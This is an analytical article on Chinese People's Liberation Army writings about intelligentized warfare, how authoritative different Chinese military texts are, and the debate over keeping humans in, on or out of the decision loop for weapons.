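# People's Liberation Army writings on human and machine roles in intelligentized warfare

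## Background: the PLA, intelligentized warfare and the decision loop

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces. It has a ground force, navy, air force and rocket force, with smaller arms for space, cyberspace, information support and logistics. Since about 2016, its officers, researchers at its academies and engineers in the state defence industry have written at length about what people and machines should each do in a war fought with artificial intelligence (AI). They ask which decisions a commander can hand to software, how many drones one person can direct, and whether a weapon may fire before anyone has approved the target. Most of these texts are arguments by individual authors and are not binding. The PLA keeps many of its key documents secret, so outsiders know less about its orders than about these published arguments.

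The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, not to the Chinese state. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, describes the PLA's first task as securing the Party's rule. The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, commands the PLA, and Party committees and political commissars supervise units at every level. Reforms that began in 2015 replaced seven military regions with five theatre commands, each able to direct troops from several services, and cut the force by about 300,000 to roughly two million. The PLA has not fought a war this century, so Chinese authors who write about AI in combat reason from theory, exercises and other countries' wars.

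### Three stages of war

Chinese military theorists divide modern war into three stages. In mechanized war (机械化), engines and armour decide the outcome. In informatized war (信息化), the side with better sensors and networks has the advantage, using them to command its forces, guide precision strikes and fight in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. In intelligentized war (智能化战争), AI and autonomous systems become decisive. For example, a tracked artillery gun belongs to the first stage, and a gun that receives target coordinates from a drone belongs to the second. In the third stage, software sorts through the drones' data, picks the target and assigns the gun.

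In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Bresnick (2024) describes the stages as successive but often overlapping, and adds that Chinese definitions of the last two remain deliberately vague. Inconsistent English translations add some confusion. Official translators usually render 智能化 as "intelligent", while foreign analysts prefer the clumsier "intelligentized", which keeps the Chinese sense of a process under way.

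Two motives recur in the Chinese case for hurrying towards the third stage, opportunity and fear of falling further behind. Bresnick quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, who called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. *China's National Defense in the New Era*, the defence white paper published by the State Council Information Office in 2019, warned of "technology surprise" and a growing generation gap in technology, and conceded that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries".

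### How the term entered official language

In the 2015 white paper, "intelligent" described equipment. It was one of the qualities listed for new weapons, alongside long range, precision, stealth and unmanned operation, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"*. Xi made intelligentization a goal for the whole force on 18 October 2017, in his report to the 19th Party Congress, the five-yearly meeting that sets the Party's line. His phrase was 加快军事智能化发展, officially translated as "speed up development of intelligent military". In the bilingual text published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the phrase is one clause in a long sentence about training, new kinds of forces and joint operations. In the same report Xi set the timetable that still governs PLA planning: mechanization basically complete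 by 2020, modernization basically complete by 2035, and "world-class forces" by the middle of the century.

The 2019 white paper brought intelligent warfare into government language as a form of war, stating that it "is on the horizon". It also acknowledged that the PLA "has yet to complete the task of mechanization", the first stage, with one year left before the deadline. Official texts since then tend to call for mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. The 14th Five-Year Plan, which the government published in March 2021, set the goal of accelerating their "integrated development".

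At the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, Xi became more specific about equipment. He called on the PLA to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" (加快无人智能作战力量发展) and to study the characteristics and laws (规律, meaning regularities) of "informatized and intelligent warfare", in the version that CSIS reproduces. *Xi's CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation*, a commentary in Australia's The Strategist, notes that Xi no longer asked for faster intelligentization in general and returned to the formula of integrated development. It attributes this to some in the PLA wanting to consolidate the earlier stages first. Some may have wanted that, and the white paper's admission about mechanization is consistent with it. But the wording is weak evidence of a change in 2022, because the formula had already appeared in the 2021 plan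 and Xi asked for faster development of uncrewed forces in the same report.

The current official wording comes from *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), the plan for 2026 to 2030 that China's legislature, the National People's Congress, adopted in March. It includes an instruction to "build an intelligentized military system" (构建智能化军事体系). The plan also calls for faster work on uncrewed intelligent forces and on means of countering them, and it keeps the formula that joins the three stages. The analyst K. Tristan Tang, who compared the plan with its two predecessors in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, writes that no earlier five-year plan under Xi had mentioned such a system.

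Analysts disagree about how important the phrase is in the plan. *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, a feature by Nishanth P for the defence publisher Janes, treats the transition as the plan's military priority. Tang puts more emphasis on military governance, military theory and the use of civilian technology. Tang's reading fits the text better, since intelligentization appears in three clauses in two chapters that also deal with budgets, procurement, logistics, personnel and border defence.

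Xi repeated the goal on 30 July 2026, two days before the anniversary of the PLA's founding, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. The state news agency Xinhua published reports in English and Chinese the next day. In the English report, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), Xi calls for wider military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and a better network information system, in order "to gradually establish an intelligent military system". The Chinese report, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), gives the phrase as 逐步构建智能化军事体系. This matches the wording of the March plan except for the adverb 逐步, "gradually". The adverb is weak evidence of a slower pace, as it may just be the usual language of a leader's speech. Xi also demanded that the gun always obey the Party, an old principle that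 is harder to interpret when weapons can fire without a human decision.

In these passages, which date from 2017 to 2026, neither Xi nor any drafter states which decisions a person must keep. Bresnick found that, as of 2024, the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare. Without such guidance, officers and researchers have been making their own proposals.

### Who writes about it

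The Academy of Military Sciences (AMS) in Beijing is the PLA's leading centre for research on theory and doctrine. Its editors compile *PLA Military Terminology*, the reference dictionary of official terms. The edition that Tang cites dates from 2011, six years before Xi's first call for intelligentization, so it lacks authoritative definitions of the newer vocabulary. Bresnick reports that, as part of the recent reforms, the leadership told the academy to combine emerging technologies with new ways of fighting.

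The National Defense University (NDU) educates senior officers, and its staff help develop the PLA's methods for joint operations, in which several services fight under one command. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), in Changsha, is the engineering school, which trains technical officers and researches computing and uncrewed systems. Its authors therefore tend to write about how a machine would carry out a task that an AMS theorist has described in general terms.

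Each service also has its own press and its own research institute, which studies the weapons and tactics that service needs. After the 2022 congress, the newspaper *People's Navy* ran a series to explain intelligent warfare to sailors. One article from the series, by Zhao and Su (2024), in *Dominating the Battlefield*, is available in an American translation and sets out the advantages of uncrewed intelligent forces. It was written to teach readers in the fleet what Xi's sentence about uncrewed forces meant for them.

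*PLA Daily* (解放军报), the PLA's official newspaper, reaches a much wider readership. Its theory pages carry signed articles, usually short and without footnotes, by officers and researchers from all of these institutions.

State defence firms build the aircraft, vehicles, missiles and electronics, and their engineers, who publish in technical journals, write a large share of the literature. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and looked most closely at the 59 that discussed obstacles. People at PLA bodies wrote 20 of those, defence-industry engineers and researchers 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. The other 11 came from authors with no stated affiliation, at firms without clear military links, or at a ministry. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies.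 An author's institution is therefore a better guide to an article's significance than the author's name, though an opinion published by someone at a senior institution is still not policy.

Theory carries more weight in the PLA than the English word suggests. The AMS dictionary defines military theory as knowledge that comes from military practice, guides it, and must be proven in it. Tang expects the current drive to modernize theory to change how the PLA plans and trains. New Regulations on Military Theory Work, which took effect on 1 March 2026, provide for annual plans and for measures of how much a piece of theory adds to combat effectiveness.

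### The decision loop

Much of the argument about people and machines draws on the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force officer John Boyd devised. Each side in a fight repeats the four steps, and the side that finishes first forces the other to react to a situation that has already changed. Chinese authors, as Bresnick summarizes them, expect AI to shorten the loop by helping a force see more clearly and its commanders decide.

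A ship's last defence against missiles, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, illustrates the steps. The radar detects an object (observe). A computer works out that the object is a missile heading for the ship (orient). A person or a machine chooses to engage it (decide). The gun fires (act), and the radar tracks the missile and the shells so that the next burst is closer.

Three phrases describe where the person stands in that cycle:

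- **Human in the loop** (人在环内 or 人在回路中): a person must approve an action before the machine takes it. The gun tracks and aims, then waits. If the operator does not press the button, it does not fire.
- **Human on the loop** (人在环上): the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The gun fires at whatever its software classes as an incoming missile, and the operator can stop it.
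- **Human out of the loop** (人在环外): the machine acts with no person able or expected to intervene during the action. Someone switched the gun on and set the limits of its fire, perhaps hours earlier, and after that it deals with each missile alone.

The phrases describe how a weapon is used, so one gun can have all three modes and a captain can change modes with a switch. They mainly concern the decision to act. In every mode the radar observes and the computer does most of the orienting, so an operator who approves a shot is approving an assessment the computer has already made.

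The choice is hard because a fast missile leaves little time for human approval. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a ship's radar first sees a missile 15 kilometres away and its gun can hit the missile only within the last two. At 300 metres a second, the missile takes 50 seconds to reach the ship and spends nearly seven of them within the gun's range, so an alert operator has time to look, think and approve. At 900 metres a second, it arrives in under 17 seconds and spends a little over two within range. The operator can still give approval while the missile is further out, but four such missiles from different directions would overwhelm one person, and the crew could die waiting for approval. In the middle position, an operator "on" the loop would have only two seconds to notice a mistake and stop the gun. The operator could rarely use that veto in practice, so the system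 would operate much as it does in the third position, even with the switch unchanged.

The human's role matters for law, accountability and the risk of unintended war. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and to hold fire when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain. The gun seldom endangers civilians far out at sea, but near a city its stray shells come down on streets, so every burst requires weighing the risk to them. States disagree about how much of that judgement a commander can make in advance. If the gun destroys an airliner, investigators can question the operator who approved the shot. If nobody approved it, the officer who chose the automatic mode, the staff who set its limits and the engineers who trained the classifier can each blame the others. A less deadly incident could also lead to escalation.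 A gun left in automatic mode during a tense patrol might fire on a foreign reconnaissance aircraft that came too close, and the other government would have minutes to judge whether Beijing had ordered an attack or a machine had followed its settings. Many of the Chinese specialists in Bresnick's sample worry that untrustworthy AI could start or widen a war, kill civilians or fire on their own side.

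## How much weight a Chinese military text carries

Outsiders have no official guidance on intelligentized warfare to read, so they piece together the PLA's views from speeches, textbooks, newspaper essays and sales material. These differ in authority, meaning the degree to which a text binds the PLA or reflects the settled view of an institution within it. A regulation binds the officers it covers, while a textbook isn't binding but reflects what an academy has agreed to teach. One lecturer's essay may do neither. A less authoritative text can still be more accurate. For example, an engineer's paper can be a better guide to what a drone can do than a general's speech.

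Analysts judge a text's authority mainly by who wrote it and who had to approve it. The most useful rules come from the research organization CNA. According to the summary of them in *Observations on PLA Studies* (Mattis 2015), an authoritative book usually has a chief editor and an editorial committee instead of a named author, and the editors have coordinated it with the relevant PLA departments.

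### From regulations to brochures

Regulations and leaders' speeches carry the most weight, because units must follow regulations and officials turn the direction set in speeches into plans and budgets. In March 2026 Zhang Xiaogang, spokesperson for the armed forces' delegation to the National People's Congress, named intelligentization among the main purposes of defence spending. Guo Yuandan (2026), writing in the newspaper *Global Times*, says this was the first time it had been named. The statement is good evidence that the leadership intends to fund intelligentization, but it doesn't show which decisions the new systems will make. Guo's article also quotes Zhang Junshe, a military expert, who says that intelligentization has only just started. Anyone citing the article needs to distinguish the two men, because Zhang Xiaogang was speaking in an official capacity and Zhang Junshe was giving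 an opinion.

Defence white papers put the government's position on record, largely for foreign readers. Chang (2015) calls that year's white paper a vehicle for international propaganda and notes that several senior colonels introduced it, whereas the US defence secretary and top general presented the American military strategy together. Mattis, in War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (2015), argues that propaganda has to contain some truth to be useful. He recommends white papers for terms and policies but warns against using them to count units or judge capabilities. The 2019 paper is therefore evidence that Beijing officially regards intelligent warfare as an emerging form of war, but not of how far the PLA has progressed with it.

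Textbooks from AMS and NDU show what the PLA teaches its officers. The best known is *The Science of Military Strategy*. AMS issued editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013, the last written by 35 researchers, and NDU publishes a separate textbook under the same title, including a 2020 edition. Taiwan in Perspective's *People's Liberation Army Textbooks* (2015) repeats the judgement of a team at RAND, a US research organization, that the three AMS editions were authoritative statements of PLA thinking on strategy. The team rated *The Science of Campaigns*, an NDU textbook on the level of war between a single battle and a whole war, just as highly. The AMS editions came out more than a decade apart, which is a long gap for a fast-changing subject such as drones, though not for Taiwan's geography.

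An unsigned editorial in *PLA Daily* gives the newspaper's institutional line. Wuthnow (2020), in testimony to a US congressional commission, quotes one from New Year's Day 2020 declaring that the armed forces would basically achieve mechanization that year. Less than six months earlier, the white paper had admitted the task was unfinished. The editorial shows what the target was and that officers were expected to sound confident about it, but not whether the armed forces met it.

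Signed articles on the same newspaper's theory pages rank lower. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, calls them "far from authoritative guidance" but adds that publication implies tacit endorsement by the military establishment. They can still be strong evidence of a gap in PLA theory. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) report in *PLA Watch #6* that in June 2025 the PLA scholars Li Jian, Yao Zhihe and Huang Yonggang used the newspaper to call for a systematic theory of drone operations, warning that drones might become a liability without one. Officers would have little reason to write this, or editors to print it, if the PLA already had a theory that satisfied them.

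Journal papers are better evidence of what researchers are working on than of what units do. Morris and colleagues list one from the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy on embodied AI, which acts through a physical body such as a robot. The paper reviews the technology and describes how uncrewed weapons might use it, so it is evidence of research interest but not of an existing weapon.

Books by retired officers, industry figures and officers writing in a personal capacity carry even less weight, even when the author is well informed. Wu Mingxi, a scientist in the state ordnance industry, published a book on intelligentized war in 2020 with 畅想 ("imagining freely") in its subtitle. Company brochures carry the least weight because their purpose is to sell. The drone maker Ziyan has advertised its Blowfish A2 armed helicopter as able to carry out precision strikes autonomously. The advertisement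 shows what Ziyan thinks buyers want, but doesn't establish that the helicopter can do this or that the PLA would allow it.

### The rules that outsiders cannot read

The texts with the most authority are mostly secret. The PLA has no single word for what Western armies call doctrine and uses several terms, including operations regulations (作战条令) and operational methods (战法). Jamestown Foundation's *The PLA's Forthcoming Fifth-Generation Operational Regulations* traces four generations of regulations, from about 1963 to 1999. In November 2020 the Central Military Commission added the *Guidelines on Joint Operations (Trial)*, the first new joint doctrine in two decades. The document has not been released to the public, but Zhao (2020), in *Top military organ issues guidelines*, a report in the state newspaper *China Daily*, states that Xi approved it and that units have received it.

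Finkelstein (2021), in *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine*, tried to reconstruct the contents of the PLA's joint operations guidelines from 37 Chinese articles. Most repeated the same official sentences, and he judged their descriptions deliberately superficial. He could establish that the guidelines rank above all other operations regulations and treat joint operations as the basic form of fighting. He acknowledged that the rest was speculation, aided by a few officially sanctioned interviews. He listed seven subjects that the guidelines probably cover, including command authority, mobilization and political work. The list does not include the division of decisions between people and machines, but little can be inferred from this omission because he was working from press coverage.

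Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether there is a rule on who can set the ship's gun described earlier to fire by itself, at what level of alert, and with what limits near civilian air routes. The US armed forces, by contrast, publish many of their main doctrinal manuals. Even the PLA's new regulations on how it should produce military theory are unavailable in full. Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, worked from a press release, a spokesperson's explanation and a series in *PLA Daily*.

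### Common reading errors

The most common error is mistaking a signed article for doctrine. *PLA Daily* discussed "dissipative warfare" (耗散战), an idea about increasing disorder in the enemy's forces, in 2023, 2025 and March 2026. Tang treats it as a concept worth watching. Three newspaper discussions support no more than that, though a headline could easily call it "China's new doctrine". In *No Easy Task*, Mattis (2015) complains that English-language reports cite retired officers and academics far more than senior commanders and the officers who devise new ways of operating.

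Some readers mistake a Chinese report on a foreign army for a Chinese plan. In June 2025 researchers from the Naval Submarine Academy, a naval unit and a shipbuilding institute published a paper listing eight military uses for uncrewed underwater vehicles, from mine clearance to swarm warfare. The title states that the subject is American vehicles, but without it the list would look like a Chinese programme. The researchers used open information from the internet. They also drew five lessons on how to develop such vehicles, which is evidence of Chinese interest. Some titles are less clear. *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系*, "AI reshapes the command support system of modern war", is a headline on the PLA's website that names no country. The site has a separate column for foreign militaries (外军), so the column is worth checking before quoting the article. Chinese writers do not always approve of the foreign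 ideas they study. Air University's *Chinese Views of All Domain Operations* (2020) describes a 2017 article in which Mu Xiaoming of the PLA's Xi'an Politics Institute accused the US Army of promoting "multi-domain battle" to secure funding.

When American concepts borrowed by Chinese writers are translated back into English, readers can mistake them for Chinese ideas, or even ancient Chinese strategy. The three loop positions, like the OODA loop itself, come from American discussions. Dahm suspects that the more unusual term "autonomous cross-domain mobile warfare" also derives from a US Army concept. But a borrowed term can also change its meaning. In Dahm's account, American writers mostly discuss AI as a way to attack forces, while Chinese authors want it chiefly for paralysing the enemy's information networks.

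The most striking authors are tempting to quote. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, by two analysts associated with a Washington defence think tank, opens with one Chinese author who expects *Star Wars* to become reality and another who expects the fantasies of mythological fiction to come true. The analysts call these writings "not authoritative" in the next sentence, but that qualification is easily lost when others repeat the quotations. Cautious articles are less likely to be repeated. One of them, *军规先于算法* (2026), "Military rules before algorithms", argued in *PLA Daily* this autumn that technical superiority does not turn into combat power by itself. It cites muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons as examples of technologies that did not change war on their own.

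Translation also introduces errors. 无人 literally means "no person", and in military use it means that nobody is on board. It applies both to a drone that a pilot flies by remote control and to one that picks its own targets. 智能 means "intelligent" and covers a wide range of software. Neither word means "autonomous", which is 自主. Xi's phrase 无人智能作战力量, which *PLA Daily* used in the headline *以系统思维推进无人智能作战力量建设* (2026), therefore means "uncrewed and intelligent combat forces". Translating it as "autonomous forces" or "forces without human control" adds a claim that is not in the Chinese. A cruder mistake is to translate 智能化战争 as "intelligence warfare", which suggests spying. The word for intelligence in that sense is 情报.

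Official translators make changes too. The English version of the 2019 white paper places intelligent warfare "on the horizon", but Dahm points out that the Chinese phrase, 初现端倪, means that its first signs are already showing. The October 2026 article on rules and algorithms uses the same phrase. After seven years, it looks more like a stock phrase that authors copy than a fresh assessment of the battlefield.

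### One sentence, read slowly

Suppose that a signed article in *PLA Daily* contains this invented sentence: 随着作战节奏加快，人将逐步退出回路, "as the tempo of operations rises, people will gradually leave the loop". An English-language report then announces that China plans to remove humans from the loop. A careful reader would check the claim in this order:

1. **The verb.** 将 means "will" and makes a forecast. An author recommending the change would more likely write 应, "should". Nothing in the sentence supports "plans".
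2. **The army.** If the previous paragraph is about American projects, the forecast may be about the United States, or about war in general.
3. **The loop.** A person can leave the loop in which a gun fires at incoming missiles and stay in the loop that decides whether to attack a port. The author may also mean only a move from "in" the loop to "on" it.
4. **The author.** An AMS researcher who helps to draft regulations deserves more attention than a lecturer with no such role. The byline may not reveal which of these the author is.
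5. **Other texts.** The reader looks for the same claim in textbooks, editorials and official speeches, and for articles that contradict it.

The last check quickly turns up a contradiction of the invented sentence. Yang Lan (2026), in a signed *PLA Daily* article of 20 October, argues that commanders must keep absolute control of core decisions when planning a joint operation. Software may filter data, run projections of rival plans and warn of risks, but humans "must" (必须) keep the authority to settle key plans and deploy core forces. Yang's argument and the invented forecast could both be right, since planning takes hours or days and missile defence takes seconds. The two articles also have the same rank, so a reader who dismisses the forecast as one person's opinion cannot then present Yang's article as proof that the PLA guarantees human control.

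The sentence would show only that one author expects people to leave some loop, and that the editors of the PLA's own newspaper found the idea fit to print on that date. It would not show that the PLA has adopted the idea or owns a weapon that works that way. If authors at several institutions repeated the forecast for years, it would be reasonable to speak of an emerging consensus, though only about the future. A CNA survey and a keyword count in War on the Rocks are attempts to measure this kind of repetition.

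### The dispute over open sources

Analysts disagree about how far to trust this material. Thomas (2020) argues forcefully for suspicion in *The Chinese Way of War*, a report by the research organization MITRE for the US Army. He warns that deception is central to Chinese strategy and that the PLA likes to "appear weak when strong". His main example is the white paper's account of unfinished mechanization, which he calls a total fabrication.

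Mattis gives less dramatic reasons for doubt. Many officers who speak publicly work in political warfare or external propaganda and write to shape foreign opinion. PLA authors often don't distinguish what the force can do from what it hopes to do. Some material is also out of date. For example, in 2013 Chinese newspapers still used "regiment" and "brigade" interchangeably for helicopter units, although some regiments had already grown into brigades.

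Yet Mattis also makes the best case for reading the literature. Armed forces that want fast, closely coordinated operations need their officers to discuss equipment and tactics, and he argues that officers can do this only in open publications. The PLA therefore could not fill its journals with falsehoods for foreigners without confusing the officers who learn from the journals. The CSBA analysts add a practical argument for using open sources, saying that US Strategic Command gave few public details about the growth of China's nuclear forces and that open-source investigators eventually exposed it.

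Thomas's method, unlike his warning, supports reading these texts as sincere. He went through more than 400 titles from *China Military Science*, a PLA journal, to find out how the PLA thinks, which makes sense only if most authors meant what they wrote. His example is also weak, because a government trying to look backward would probably not have let its military newspaper promise, months later, that mechanization was nearly done. Tang collects complaints in which *PLA Daily* accuses researchers of military theory of chasing quick results and exaggerating their achievements. This suggests that a reader should worry at least as much about authors who inflate their results to please superiors as about authors who hide strength from foreigners.

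Deliberate deception is most likely in texts written for outsiders, such as white papers, English-language statements and brochures, and less likely in a Chinese-language journal that few foreigners read. This makes evidence about human control hard to weigh, because a white paper has high authority but a foreign audience, while a staff officer's complaint about a missing theory has little authority but no obvious reason to mislead.

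## Humans in, on and out of the loop in PLA writing

Chinese military authors agree that machines will take over more of the fighting but disagree about how much of the decision-making they will take over. Some hold that a human must always decide. Others expect humans to move from approving machines' actions to supervising them. A smaller group expects humans to leave the loop in some kinds of combat. The evidence comes almost entirely from non-binding articles in *PLA Daily* and other official newspapers.

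### Approval, supervision and exit

Yang Lan, whose October article on joint planning insisted that commanders keep control of core decisions, describes the approval view as "people set the direction, machines run the projections, people decide" (人定方向、机器推演、人做决断). A *PLA Daily* article published on 31 December 2024 takes the same position on battlefield command. *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a South China Morning Post report reprinted by The Star, summarizes it. The *PLA Daily* writer preferred an arrangement in which "humans plan and AI executes" because AI lacks self-awareness, operates within limits set in advance by its algorithms, and cannot take responsibility for its actions. The Star's headline attributes the warning to China's military, but the source is a single newspaper article.

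Yang's version is less strict than the formula. Yang wants software to compare the plan with events and adjust it within minutes or even seconds. The strategic limits, core aims and overall layout stay fixed, but authority over tactics, details and improvised tasks can change. No commander can approve adjustments that arrive every few seconds, so in practice software would make many of the decisions within a plan set by a person.

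That arrangement is already close to the supervision view. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a survey for the research organization CNA, describe two authors who took it further in 2019. In their scheme, people deploy the force, choose targets, assign missions and define success, and the weapons then scout, strike and assess the damage by themselves.

Li Minghai went further in *PLA Daily* in January 2019. Li used the 2016 match in which Google's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go as a model, and concluded that deep neural networks would take people "out of the loop" of command. Li expected the current roles to reverse, with people supporting the decisions of machines. *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (Wang and Dotson 2019) identifies Li as a senior colonel and experienced teacher at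 the National Defense University, which makes the forecast harder to dismiss as fringe, though it is still one officer's opinion. Writers who expect humans to leave the loop usually argue that combat will become too fast and complicated for a human brain.

Some PLA authors who expect humans to leave the loop fear the consequences. An essay in *PLA Daily* (2020) lists among the dangers of military AI that human supervision may weaken greatly or even disappear, from tactics up to strategy. It imagines an automated war in which software quickly picks out targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, and designs the strikes, leaving so little time to respond that each side is tempted to shoot first. The essay describes the pressure behind this as a prisoner's dilemma in which humans could leave the loop without any government wanting it, because no major power dares to fall behind and each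 therefore adopts systems it knows to be unreliable.

### The article of 12 November 2026

*把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasping the features of combat systems' evolution towards intelligence"), a *PLA Daily* article by Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng (2026), contains all three positions. Like Yang's article, it is a signed contribution. Its byline gives no institution.

The authors think the current practice of sending orders down a hierarchy is too slow. They want commanders to do more of their work beforehand by writing rules of engagement, limits of authority and a logic for cooperation. A great many "micro decision centres" (微决策中心) would then sense, judge, decide and act within those rules.

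The relationship between human and machine, they write, moves from level-by-level approval "in the loop" to supervision and intervention "on the loop", and "may eventually" (最终可能) reach rapid self-adaptation "out of the loop". The human changes from an operator into a rule designer and final arbiter (最终裁决者). They also divide the whole evolution into three undated stages. Forces first add AI to their existing structure, then rebuild the structure around it with partial autonomy, and finally field systems that sense, decide, coordinate and improve by themselves.

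The rest of the article is about risk. It warns that a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect may make mistakes that nobody notices in time, and that responsibility for its behaviour will be hard to assign. It calls for stability tests before a system enters service, records that let investigators trace the system's output, and points in the decision chain where a person reviews that output. It also says the system should hand the judgement to a person when its confidence is low. A paragraph on arms races and missing international rules demands that humanity's "final control" (最终控制权) be made clear.

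The forecast that humans may leave the loop and the demand that they keep final control contradict each other less than they first appear to, because a writer can predict a development and still call for limits on it. The two claims can also apply to different decisions. For example, a person may have no part in steering a drone around a missile but still decide whether the drone takes off.

The article's account of the last stage still contains a conflict. The authors write that the more autonomous a system becomes, the more it needs people to constrain it with rules and to "supervise and intervene" (监督干预), the same four characters they used to describe the position *on* the loop. They therefore require people to intervene at a stage when people may be outside the loop and unable to do so. They could answer that people would leave individual engagements but supervise the system as a whole,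 for instance by recalling every drone at once. That is a sensible position, but the article does not make this distinction.

The authors also want systems to evolve "online" during a war, updating their algorithms as they fight, so a rule designer who tested a system in March may not know how it behaves in June. They ask for simulated checks throughout the system's operation but do not require a person to approve each update. Their account is consistent if "final control" means authority over aims, rules and the off switch, but not if it means that a person could stop any particular attack.

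### Counting the views

CNA's survey covers only the first three years of the debate. Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched for "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" in articles published between 18 October 2017, the day of Xi's report to the 19th Party Congress, and 1 December 2020. They found 52 articles and coded them by theme. *PLA Daily* published 69 per cent of them. The others appeared in *Study Times*, *China Social Science News*, *China National Defense News*, *Science & Technology Daily* and *China Youth Daily*. Authors affiliated with the Academy of Military Sciences wrote more than a quarter of the articles.

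Most of these authors expected humans to stay dominant. They generally put humans in command at the strategic level, where they would decide when to start fighting, what the plan is and when to stop, but disagreed about direct human control below that level. One article argued that people should stay in control throughout the OODA loop. Another, by Li Xu, said commanders at every level must make their decisions in person and called total machine autonomy a disaster for the human race. Others saw people mainly as planners and staff officers behind the scenes. A minority thought machines would eventually replace people completely. The survey reports that 34 of the 52 articles discussed human-machine teaming, but it gives no numbers for the two camps beyond "most" and "a minority".

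The camps also overlap. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite the same article by Li Minghai for the claim that machines cannot replace human ingenuity and for the forecast that they will take people out of the loop. They cite Chai Shan among those who call people the decisive factor in war, and again for the idea that AI command systems will run the OODA loop so well that they replace humans. He Lei is also in both camps. Loose footnoting could explain some of this, but Sheng, Liang and Song make both claims in one article five years later. Many authors evidently think people can remain primary in war even if they are absent from a particular fight.

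A newer and much larger count covers *PLA Daily* alone. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, collected more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and narrowed them to about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. The number of articles that explicitly left the final decision on operations that use AI to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number that mentioned AI, intelligentization or uncrewed systems rose from 967 to 2,513.

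By those figures, 4.7 per cent of AI-related articles asserted human authority in 2018 and 6.1 per cent did in 2025. The rise is even smaller relative to the number of articles linking AI to command, the most relevant comparison, because that number roughly tripled. *PLA Daily* therefore repeats the principle far more often mainly because it publishes far more about AI and command. Still, Lim's data show that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the principle.

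Lim's figures come from searching full texts for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, not from classifying articles by hand, which limits what else we can conclude from them. Lim counted "human-in-the-loop" among the expressions that affirm the commander's authority. Sheng, Liang and Song use the Chinese equivalent for a stage that they say armies will leave behind, so a search of this kind could count an article like theirs as a defence of human control. Lim cautions that the figures measure how often the newspaper frames an issue in a certain way and are not interpretations of each article.

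Lim also published no count of articles predicting that humans will leave the loop, so the ratio between the views remains unknown for the later period too. Lim treats the repetition as evidence of institutional commitment, because nothing appears in *PLA Daily* without authorization. By the same reasoning, the forecasts of humans leaving the loop were also authorized. The repeated message is more likely to be the institution's position, but the forecasts are evidently permitted.

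### Why a person should decide

The oldest argument for human primacy comes from Marxist and Maoist thought. Mao Zedong wrote in *On Protracted War* (1938) that weapons matter in war but people decide it. Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. People, and not weapons, are the decisive factor in war.
2. AI is a weapon, however advanced, because people must invent, build and manage it.
3. People therefore remain the decisive factor in intelligentized war.
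4. People must therefore control the machines in combat.

The doctrine that people are decisive does not imply that a person must be present when a weapon fires, because people can also be decisive by designing the weapon well. Fu Wanjuan, Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei, whom Pollpeter and Kerrigan list among the writers who call people decisive, expected people to exert influence through software, data and the choice of goals, while AI carried out the mission without a human operator.

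The first step is also open to question. Ma Rongsheng, another author in the CNA sample, counted "indestructible political beliefs" and heroism among the qualities that let a weaker force win. Robots have neither, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan point out that AI could reduce the value of indoctrination and willpower, which the PLA has long claimed as its own advantages. Even so, an author in the Party's military newspaper can hardly deny that people decide wars, so the phrase "decisive factor" is poor evidence of what role that author wants humans to have.

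A different argument for keeping people in command is that war is an art. Good commanders win by surprising the enemy and must act on incomplete information, while machines calculate precisely but do not come up with anything new. Li Xu supported this with the PLA's history of beating stronger armies through flexible tactics, which Li thought no machine could imitate. This argument depends on uncertainty persisting despite better sensors. A *PLA Daily* article last month on uncertainty in intelligentized command, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), maintained that AI has not removed uncertainty from command but has embedded it less visibly in every link of the chain.

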